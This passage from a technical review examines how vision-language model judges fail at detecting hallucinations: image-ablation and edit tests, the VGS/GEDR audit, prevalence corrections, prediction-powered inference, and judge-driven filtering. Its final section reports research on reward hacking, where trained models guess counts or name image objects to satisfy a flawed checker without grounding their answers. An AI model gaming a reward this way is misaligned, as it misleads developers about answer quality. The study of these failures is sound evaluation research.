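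| Unnecessary-image | Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Stay the same | 0.905 |
| Visual-transformation | Image rotated, mirrored, recoloured and so on | Stay the same | 0.835 |
| Texture-insertion | Words from the question printed on the image | Stay the same | 0.874 |

Two metrics produce these results. In both, y is the original score and y′ is the score after the change. Bias-Deviation applies where the score should fall, and Bias-Conformity where it should stay the same:

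Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − y′, 0) ÷ (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − y′| ÷ max(y − 1, 10 − y)

If a score falls from 9 to 3 after the image turns black, the Bias-Deviation is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If it falls from 9 to 7 after a harmless change, the Bias-Conformity is 1 − 2 ÷ 8, also 0.75. Higher is better for both, but a judge that gives every answer the same score gets a perfect Bias-Conformity. Some supposedly harmless changes also make true claims false. For example, mirroring a picture reverses the positions in "the mug is to the left of the kettle".

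Judges nearly always lowered the score for an unrelated question, but much less reliably for a missing or unrelated image. The differences between judges were large:

| Judge | Bias-Deviation, black image | Bias-Deviation, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
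| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |

GPT-5.1 is far more capable than Qwen3-VL-8B, yet its scores fell less. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically as a judge, did worse on both checks than the 7-billion-parameter version.

A judge may also detect that the image is wrong and disregard the mismatch. In one example, Lee and colleagues replaced a scanned financial report with a picture of elephants. The answer added up figures from the report, and the judge identified the picture as unrelated but graded the arithmetic anyway. A judge has much less scope to do this when it must decide whether the image shows a particular claim to be true than when it must give an overall score.

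Letting judges answer "N/A" helped only partly. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B used this option in roughly half of the cases with a missing image or question, but LLaVA-Critic-7B rarely did. When the judges gave a score, it was still usually too high. Instructing the judge to inspect the question, then the image, then the answer raised Qwen3-VL's average over the nine types from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, but made the judges less stable under harmless changes.

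If a three-label judge relies on the image, replacing the image with a black one should change its label for most claims about the scene to unverifiable. Swapping in a different image should change many grounded labels to contradicted, but a claim that was already contradicted may well be false of the new image too, so its label may not change. The check is therefore most useful on claims that people have labelled grounded.

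If a judge changes its verdict when given a blank image, that is weak evidence that it uses what an image shows. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when given a blank image and 57% when given a different picture. For four open judges, the figures were 24% and 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest gap, at 90% and 33%. A judge with this pattern may respond mainly to whether there is a picture at all.

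A changed verdict can be a sign of instability. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that irrelevant images destabilised judges' verdicts about text alone, although the judges were told to disregard the images.

Blank images are also useful for studying single claims. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a claim when it sees the real image and when it sees one that lacks the relevant information. If the claim is about equally likely in both cases, its plausibility comes from the text. Chen and colleagues use a blank image to separate hallucinations that a model would have written without the picture from those that depend on it. Detectors that use a model's internal signals beat other detectors on the first kind, but not necessarily on the second.

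### Editing the image to make a false claim true

A more precise test changes only the detail that a claim is about. If an editor adds a third mug to the kitchen photo, the claim that there are three mugs becomes true, and the judge should change its label from contradicted to grounded. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses a simulated grid world for a similar test of whether a judge changes its verdict for the right reason.

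Khanbayov and Kurban built such a test for judges that check written reasoning about an image. For each image they prepared a correct text and a version with one false visual detail, then edited the image so that the false detail became true. They also re-encoded the original image, which changes the file slightly but not what it shows. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

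A judge that ignores the image scores 0 because its verdict never changes, and a judge that is always right scores 1. A judge that uses the image can also score low if it misreads the edited detail, so a low score alone doesn't show that a judge ignores the image.

To distinguish the two, Khanbayov and Kurban also measure how often the judge scores the correct text above the false one on the unedited image. They call this grounded-error detection, or GEDR. The relationship between the two measures depends on three quantities:

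- p1 is the share of original images in which the judge reads the detail correctly.
- p2 is the share of edited images in which it does so.
- d is the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding.

The derivation needs three assumptions. The image must affect the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the text. The judge must score the correct and false texts by the same standard. When the judge misreads the original image, its misreading must not match the false detail.

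For the original photo, the correct text describes two mugs and the false text describes three. If the judge counts two mugs, it scores the correct text higher. If it counts four, neither text matches and both get the same score. The judge therefore scores the correct text higher exactly when it counts the mugs correctly, so GEDR = p1.

For the edit, the text stays at three mugs. The judge rejects it on the original photo, because by the third assumption it never sees three there. On the edited photo, it accepts the text only if it sees the new mug. The verdict therefore changes in a share p2 of the cases, and subtracting the changes caused by re-encoding gives VGS = p2 − d. Combining the two results gives:

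p1 − p2 = GEDR − VGS − d

The left side is the drop in reading accuracy after the edit, which Khanbayov and Kurban call the edit-miss rate. VisualPRM, a model trained to score steps of visual reasoning, has an average VGS of 0.57 and an average GEDR of 0.85, a gap of 0.28. Re-encoding changed about 3% of its verdicts, and subtracting these leaves an edit-miss rate of 0.25. Under the assumptions, it read the original detail correctly 85% of the time and the edited one 60% of the time. Its VGS alone would make its verdicts seem much less dependent on the image than they are.

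A GEDR clearly above 0.5 also shows that the judge used the image, even if its VGS is low. When the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that doesn't use the image has no reason to prefer the correct one and should choose it at most half of the time.

### What the audit of nine judges found

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on images from four datasets: 100 from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. The table shows each judge's averages.

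| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

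VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on the 16 MathVista images, and chance could easily explain it. The same order held on all four datasets for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the team had predicted in writing beforehand.

In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 although GEDR was above 0.5. Khanbayov and Kurban count these as false alarms, cases where an auditor relying on VGS would wrongly reject a judge for ignoring the image. But in four of the six, GEDR was between 0.51 and 0.58, which is weak evidence with so few images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, with a GEDR of 0.71, and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA are more convincing.

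Llama's result is the most extreme. Each image is a map of the United States with one state highlighted, and the text names that state's capital. Llama scored the correct text above the false one for all 22 maps, a GEDR of 1.00, but its VGS was 0.00. By the formula, this means it read every original map correctly and missed every edit. Its verdict also didn't change when the image was blank or swapped.

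A follow-up test suggests that the false alarm, though real, came from the threshold used to turn scores into verdicts, not from a failure to detect the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban convert each judge's numerical score into a yes or no. Llama's average score shifted by 1.7 points after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between no and yes. Recording the scores as well as the labels would reveal such cases.

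The maps also show how easily a test can give away the answer. In an early version, the text named the highlighted state, so judges without the image could spot a wrong capital from their knowledge of geography. After the team removed the name, these judges could still spot the false capital because it was usually missing from the question's multiple-choice options. They scored close to 1 on GEDR both times. Fixing this cut the set from 48 maps to 22 and lowered their scores to between 0.36 and 0.64. Anyone using GEDR should therefore also run it without the image, because the image-blind rate may not be 0.5 in practice.

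The formula also fails for details with only two possible values, such as whether one bar is taller than another. A judge that misreads the original can only read the false value, which breaks the third assumption. A judge that always reads the comparison backwards changes its verdict after every edit and gets a VGS of 1, although it is never right. HallusionBench and MathVista both have two-valued details, so half of each average in the table comes from datasets where the formula doesn't strictly hold. On ChartQA, which has the larger of the two remaining samples, VisualPRM has a VGS of 0.54, a GEDR of 0.69 and no changes from re-encoding, which puts missed edits at 0.15 instead of 0.25.

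It is also unclear why judges miss edits. Khanbayov and Kurban varied the size of the edits to bars in ChartQA and found that larger edits did not change more verdicts for three of four judges, and had only a tiny effect for the fourth. This suggests that judges don't miss edits simply because they are hard to see.

The test is also hard to apply to ordinary photographs. The team tried recolouring objects in photos from the GQA dataset, but after seven rounds of fixes people still accepted only 70% of the edits, short of the required 95%. Some changes were too faint to notice, and some photos contained a second object like the recoloured one. The published results therefore give little evidence about claims such as "the kettle is red".

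### Two videos with opposite right answers

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, test the judge on pairs of short videos that begin and end the same way but differ in between. In one example, an object moves under shuffled cups and takes a different route in each video. The judge receives the same two descriptions with each video, one correct for each, and must choose correctly both times to get the pair right. An image-blind judge gives the same answer to both videos, so it is right on exactly half the videos but never gets a pair right. Guessing independently on each video gets 25% of pairs right on average.

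The table shows results for 60 pairs, with each judge either answering immediately or writing out its reasoning first.

| Judge | Pairs right, immediate answer | Pairs right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 25% |

When they answered immediately, all four judges were right on 49% to 53% of single videos. Their low paired scores show that they usually chose the same description for both videos in a pair, rather than guessing each time. They may still have seen the frames correctly, because replacing the video with a written list of the moves barely helped. A list of the object's position after each move brought all four to 100%. The judges had trouble working out that position from the moves, and writing out their reasoning helped three of them.

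Reasoning did not help in the same way on 400 natural videos, where the judge first had to find the relevant event. Weng and Huang paired each true statement with a false one that either denied the event happened or changed a detail of it. With reasoning, Qwen and InternVL became about 23 points less accurate on the denials. Qwen's written reasoning suggests that the model often failed to find the event and concluded that it never happened.

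On the natural videos, a judge could also score well on denials, which are false claims that an event did not happen, without seeing the video. InternVL, answering immediately, recognised 86.5% of denials as false with the video and 74.6% without it. Denials are an unrealistic test because VLMs seldom make that mistake. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from another VLM, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. Choosing the judge with the highest accuracy on denials would mean choosing InternVL, which was 8.9 points less accurate on changed details than the best judge on those.

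### Which checks show use and which show correctness

A judge can use the image and still be wrong, or be right without using it, so image use and accuracy have to be checked separately. In the audit by Khanbayov and Kurban, VisualPRM had the second-highest average VGS, but when picking the best of several answers, it chose a visually wrong one for 42% of the charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much lower VGS but did so for about 10%.

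| Check | Does a good result show that the judge uses the image? | Does it show that the judge is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | No, if the text gives the labels away | Yes, for similar claims |
| Higher accuracy with the image than without | Yes | Only as far as the accuracy itself does |
| Verdict changes for a blank image | Only that it reacts to a missing picture | No |
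| Verdict changes for a swapped image | Partly, if harmless changes have little effect | No |
| High VGS | Yes | No, since a judge that is always wrong can score 1 |
| GEDR clearly above the rate without the image | Yes | Yes, for the planted errors |
| Both verdicts right when the evidence changes | Yes, if well above guessing | Yes, for those pairs |

For claim labels, the most informative check is probably a version of the paired test. A developer pairs one claim with two similar photos, one showing it to be true and one showing it to be false, and gives credit only if the judge labels both correctly. Using real photos avoids the problems with editing. Adding a third photo in which something hides the relevant detail would also test the unverifiable label, and a judge that ignores the image could not get all three right except by chance.

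## How judge errors distort rates, rankings and training data

A judge that misses half of the contradicted claims does not simply halve the hallucination rate, because it also flags some claims that are not contradicted. In the invented table of 1,000 claims above, people labelled 85% of the claims grounded, 5% unverifiable and 10% contradicted. The judge called 2% of the grounded claims contradicted, 10% of the unverifiable ones and 50% of the contradicted ones. The share it reports as contradicted is therefore:

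0.85 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.072, or 7.2%

The other two labels work the same way. If p is the list of true shares and M is the confusion matrix with each row divided by its total, the list of reported shares is:

q = Mᵀp

The superscript T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped, so each reported share adds up contributions from all three kinds of claim.

| Measure | True | Reported |
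|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Unverifiable | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Contradicted | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hallucination rate, unverifiable claims excluded | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Hallucination rate, unverifiable claims counted as hallucinations | 15.0% | 13.7% |

The last rate comes closest to the truth, partly because confusing unverifiable claims with contradicted ones does not affect it.

The size and even the direction of the error depend on the answering model. Suppose the judge always detects 50% of the contradicted claims and wrongly flags 2.4% of the others (22 of 900), as in the table.

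| True share of contradicted claims | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 16.7% |

This judge nearly triples the rate of a very accurate model and almost halves that of a poor one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel. Here it is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

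### Correcting a reported rate

Epidemiologists had the same problem with screening tests, which miss some cases of a disease and raise false alarms for healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It uses two properties of the test. For a judge, sensitivity is its recall for contradicted claims, and specificity is the share of all other claims that it does not call contradicted. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same relationship:

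reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9756. Applying the formula to its reported rate of 7.2% gives 0.0476 ÷ 0.4756, which recovers the true rate of 10%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags contradicted claims no more often than other claims. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the reported rate. With a J of 0.48, an error of one percentage point becomes about two points. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%, J is 0.1 and the same error becomes ten points. When J is 0, the formula cannot give an answer, because the reported rate would be the same whatever the true rate was.

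Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a text task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it then labelled 5% of pairs similar, the correction would put the true rate at about 2.2%. If GPT-5.4 had made six mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three, which could easily happen by chance, the correction would have given a negative rate.

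To show this uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, resampling the papers and randomly varying the error rates each time, and reported the range containing 95% of the results. Resampling whole papers matters because pairs from the same paper are related. Claims about the same image are also related, so a similar calculation for visual claims should resample whole images.

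The correction extends to three labels by solving the first equation for p, which gives p = (Mᵀ)⁻¹q. This only works if the judge treats the three kinds of claim differently. If it assigned each label at the same rate to unverifiable and contradicted claims, two rows of M would be identical and no calculation could separate the shares of those two kinds of claim.

Correcting a judge's rates with its confusion matrix makes them noisier, even when the correction works. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and used the middle grades too often. They estimated its confusion matrix from 200 papers with known grades. The correction moved the estimated number of weak accepts from 312 to 265, close to the true 250. But it moved the estimate for weak rejects from 322 to 280, about as far from the true 300 as before. Both estimates also became three to five times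 noisier. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories when there are too few labels, which for visual claims would usually mean losing the unverifiable label.

Merging grounded and unverifiable claims into one label can also bias the corrected rate. The judge in the table wrongly labels 2% of grounded claims and 10% of unverifiable ones as contradicted, so its specificity depends on the mix of the two. Suppose another model's claims are 60% grounded, 30% unverifiable and 10% contradicted. The judge would label 9.2% as contradicted, and the two-label formula, using the specificity measured on the original mix, would correct that to 14.2%. The three-label correction would give the true 10%.

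The same thing happens if a judge detects object errors more often than counting errors and the new model makes more counting errors. One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each type of claim. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's detection and false-alarm rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

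In the following invented example, the judge detects errors more easily in one model's answers than in the other's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of contradicted claims | 10% | 12% |
| Share of those that the judge detects | 80% | 50% |
| False alarms among all other claims | 2% | 2% |
| Reported rate | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 10% | 12% |
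| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 65% | 12.4% | 9.1% |

If model A makes errors in 10% of its claims, and the judge detects 80% of those errors but wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, A's reported error rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%. If model B makes errors in 12% of its claims but the judge detects only half of them, B's reported rate is 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 7.8%. B therefore looks better than A despite making more errors. With the other figures unchanged, this happens whenever the judge detects fewer than 67% of B's errors, which could occur if B belongs to the same family as the judge and misreads the same details. Stronger models also tend to make errors that are harder to detect, so a judge may exaggerate their lead even when it ranks them correctly.

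Correcting each model with its own error rates restores the true order. Correcting both with the average sensitivity makes the mistake worse, because A's apparent deficit grows from 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points. This follows from the formula. When both models share one sensitivity and one specificity, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

corrected difference = reported difference ÷ J

As long as J is positive, a shared correction can stretch the gap between two models but can never change their order.

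*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data, though with text instead of images. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, the judge rejected the reasoning behind about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's.

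The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

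Gemma was better at biology, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it well behind. The shared correction placed it even further behind, with an interval far from the true value. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use, because the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers.

Sharing a judge's error rates between models can mislead even when the rates don't clearly differ. On maths questions, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that chance could explain, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Raw verdicts can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models by similar amounts, so its raw difference of +2.5 points almost matched the true +2.6.

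Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions about images, gets ten wrong and grades other models against its own answers. A model that answers all 100 correctly agrees with the judge on 90. A model that repeats five of the judge's mistakes and answers the other 95 questions correctly agrees with it on 95, so it gets the higher grade. Whenever all the models are right wherever the judge is right, the more accurate ones get lower grades. Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, but Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate on the general knowledge test MMLU, badly scrambled the order of ten leading models when it graded them on that test.

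A judge that agrees closely with the true labels can still distort rates and rankings. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of cases, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, it can be trusted to rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, that is ten percentage points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, and ranking them reliably would require agreement above 99%.

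### Adding a random sample of human labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures the judge's net error on a random sample and subtracts it:

1. The judge labels all the claims.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. A program subtracts people's rate on the sample from the judge's rate on the same sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this difference the rectifier.
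4. The program subtracts the rectifier from the judge's rate on the remaining claims.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and people label a random 1,000 of them, with the results in the table of 1,000 claims. The judge's rate on the sample is 7.2% and people's is 10.0%, so the rectifier is −2.8 percentage points. If the judge calls 7.6% of the other 9,000 claims contradicted, the estimate is 7.6% + 2.8%, or 10.4%. With n claims in the human sample and N others, the 95% margin of error is:

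1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) ÷ n + variance of judge ÷ N)

Each label is 1 for contradicted and 0 for anything else. N is usually large, so the first term matters most. That term is small only if the judge and people usually agree.

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's, which can also be estimated from the sample. For these 10,000 claims, it is about 0.58. The table compares four estimates from the same data, assuming the claims are independent.

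| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 10.0% | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 10.8% | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.4% | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ | 10.2% | ±1.6 points |

Rogan and Gladen's correction does worse than using the human labels alone. It uses the human sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the 10% contradicted rate that people found in that sample. The two prediction-powered methods do better, but the 9,000 extra judge labels narrow the margin of error only slightly.

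Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled sample to come from the same population as the other claims. If a developer reuses the old sample for a new model with 20% contradicted claims, the same judge will label about 12.0% as contradicted, and adding the old sample's correction of 2.8 points gives only 14.8%. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the right 20% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason when the human labels come from older data. But a new model may make different kinds of errors, and then both methods fail.

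It is safest to draw a separate random sample of each answering model's answers for human labelling. In the ranking example, model A needs a correction of +0.2 percentage points and model B needs +4.2. Pooling the human labels would add 2.2 points to both and leave them in the wrong order. The samples also have to be random. SHEEP selected half of its VLM answers with the help of a judge, and a correction from such a sample would need to weight each answer to reflect its chance of selection.

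Separate samples do not guarantee an accurate estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.2 points, with a confidence interval of 9.0 to 19.5. Gemma did lead, but by 4.8 points, which is outside the interval. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so an unlucky choice of questions may explain the overestimate. PPI++ produced a similar overestimate with the study's other judge on the same split of questions.

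### How many human labels a judge can save

With enough judge labels, PPI++ can reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For the judge in the table of 1,000 claims, the correlation is 0.55 and its square is 0.30, so about 700 human labels plus a very large number of judge labels would give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

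Comparing two models takes more labels than measuring one. People would have to label about 1,900 claims from each model to reduce the margin of error on the difference between them to two percentage points. With unlimited judge labels as well, people would still have to label about 1,000 from each, far more than the one or two hundred claims that validation studies often use.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to comparisons between systems and tested it on six sets of machine translations. When two systems process the same inputs, the researcher can subtract one system's score from the other's on each input. The saving then depends on how well the judge reproduces these differences:

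share of human labels saved ≈ (correlation between human and judge score differences)²

They average this over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. Because squaring removes the sign, even a judge whose scores run opposite to people's can save labels, since the correction reverses its scores. With the best weight, the method is always at least as precise as human labels alone, but in practice the weight is also an estimate.

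Comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs for each. With two VLMs, a researcher could pair their answers about the same image and compare the share of contradicted claims in each answer. Individual claims don't pair up, because the two models may mention different things.

Dorner and colleagues proved a stricter limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose 10 of a model's 100 claims are wrong and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge catches all 10 errors and raises 10 false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and the judge reduces the human labels needed by 44%. If all 10 wrong verdicts are misses, it flags nothing and saves no labels. As model errors become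 rarer, the best-case saving approaches 50% but never reaches it.

This matters most for the newest models. People found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences in HalDec-Bench, so a judge must be right about more than 93.5% of them before it can save more than half. Exceeding that limit doesn't guarantee a large saving. The judge in the table of 1,000 claims is wrong about whether a claim is contradicted in 7.2% of cases, compared with the model's 10% error rate, but it saves only 30%. In experiments with language models, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

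Rogan and Gladen's correction needs an even better judge to compete with human labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the claims are wrong, and about 93% when 10% are wrong. None of the seven judges they checked met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

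### Filtering training data with a judge

Developers also use judge labels to choose training data. A filter can tolerate some judge errors because it can discard every sentence whose label is uncertain. Saito and colleagues used the smaller Llama-4 to score the sentences in HalDec-Bench and kept the 20% with the highest scores. In GPT-4o's captions, this cut the share of incorrect sentences from 8.2% to 5.0%, although the judge's AUROC on those captions was only 67.8%. The reduction was larger for weaker captioning models such as ShareGPT.

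For GPT-4o, the filter keeps about 2,560 of 12,790 sentences. About 130 of the kept sentences are incorrect, compared with about 210 in a random selection of the same size. If the scores of correct and incorrect sentences followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 67.8% would bring the share of errors down to about 3%. The actual share is 5.0%, which suggests that the judge gave some incorrect sentences very high scores. Some of the sentences labeled incorrect may be correct, since about 3% of the benchmark's human labels are wrong.

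Saito and colleagues also tested whether filtering captions improves a model trained on them. Qwen-2 wrote 5 million captions, and a newer model, Qwen3-VL, scored how well each one matched its image. They then trained CLIP, which matches images with text, on about 1 million captions chosen either at random or by score. The table shows how often CLIP's top five results included the right match.

| Test | No extra training | Random captions | Filtered captions |
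|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, finding an image from text | 54.5% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| COCO, finding text from an image | 74.0% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| Flickr8k, finding an image from text | 80.4% | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| Flickr8k, finding text from an image | 90.2% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

Filtering beat random selection in three of the four tests, by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Filtering with an imperfect judge can therefore still improve training data, at least when there are enough captions to discard most of them.

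Filtering captions with a judge raises the share of errors that the judge is bad at catching. Suppose a set of captions contains 50 object errors and 50 counting errors, and the judge catches 80% of the object errors and 30% of the counting errors. After filtering, 10 object errors and 35 counting errors remain. There are fewer errors overall, but the share that are counting errors has risen from 50% to 78%. Filtering may also change what the captions are about. The smaller Llama-4 gives higher scores to general opening sentences, so keeping only the top 20% probably removes many of the specific details that make a caption useful.

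### Detectors that learn from a judge

Some developers use a judge's labels to train a smaller, faster hallucination detector. The detector learns to predict what the judge would say, which is not always what is true. If the judge's mistakes are random, the detector learns this score for each claim:

score = false-alarm rate + J × probability that the claim is contradicted

The detector can still rank claims correctly, because claims that are more likely to be contradicted get higher scores. But the highest scores are too low. With the judge from the table, a claim that is 90% likely to be contradicted gets a score of only 45%, so a detector that flags scores above 50% would miss it. A small set of human labels is enough to find a better threshold.

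Systematic mistakes are harder to fix. If the judge accepts nearly every wrong count, a detector trained on its labels will learn to accept them too. Moving the detector's threshold doesn't help, because wrong counts get the same scores as right ones. Adding more labels from the same judge reinforces the mistake.

Testing the detector on the judge's labels hides the problem. An exact copy of the judge in the table would score 100% while missing half of the contradicted claims. A developer relying on this test would choose that copy over a perfect detector, which would score only 92.8% because each of the judge's 72 mistakes would count against it.

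Calibration has the same weakness. IntroConformal, for example, keeps the expected share of false claims below a chosen limit, but it relies on a model to label claims as false. If such a model misses half of the false claims and never labels a true claim as false, a 5% limit on claims labelled false allows up to 10% of claims to be false.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a similar problem in systems that search for documents and write answers. Developers use language models to filter training data, create labels and rank results. They then grade the finished system with the same kind of model, so the grade partly measures how well the system imitates its judge.

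### When a judge supplies the reward

Judge errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in filtering, because training pushes the answering model towards whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a model gains 1 point for each claim that the judge labels grounded and loses 1 point for each that it labels contradicted. If the judge catches 90% of wrong colours and labels the rest grounded, the model loses 0.8 points on average for a wrong colour. If the judge catches only 30% of wrong counts, the model gains 0.4 points on average for a wrong count. A model that can't count the mugs in an image then gets a higher reward for guessing a number than for leaving it out. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's reward rises without its answers getting better.

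Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with several automatic rewards, then used a much larger VLM to check their answers for reward hacking. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen during training than among all answers, which suggests training was creating new failures as well as preserving old ones.

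The team also added a visual-evidence check to a reward that already compared answers with a reference. On questions where a model has to decide whether to answer or refuse, a program checked whether the answer mentioned things in the picture. This raised the hacking rate by two to three percentage points at all four model sizes, because a model could satisfy the check by naming objects without basing its answer on them. On questions about charts, a VLM judge checked the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

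This judge labeled each answer as grounded (2 points before weighting), partially grounded (0.5) or not grounded (−2). "Partially grounded" included answers that mixed supported claims with ones the image could not confirm, so an answer with some unverifiable content still earned a small bonus.

Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps as a reward only when the checker is reliable. Their results fit that conclusion but don't isolate the effect of reliability, because the two checks differed in task as well as checker. The same VLM supplied the chart reward and measured the hacking rate after training. If the trained models learned to exploit the VLM's errors, the measurement would miss those cases, and the study had no large set of human labels to reveal them. The fall of 1.5 percentage points in the hacking rate could therefore be partly real improvement and partly better imitation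 of what the judge accepts.

Using a judge's verdicts as a training reward does not always do much damage. When Hu and colleagues trained a captioning model this way, the share of errors that their method missed hardly changed. But their judge compared captions with human descriptions, which the model could not influence.

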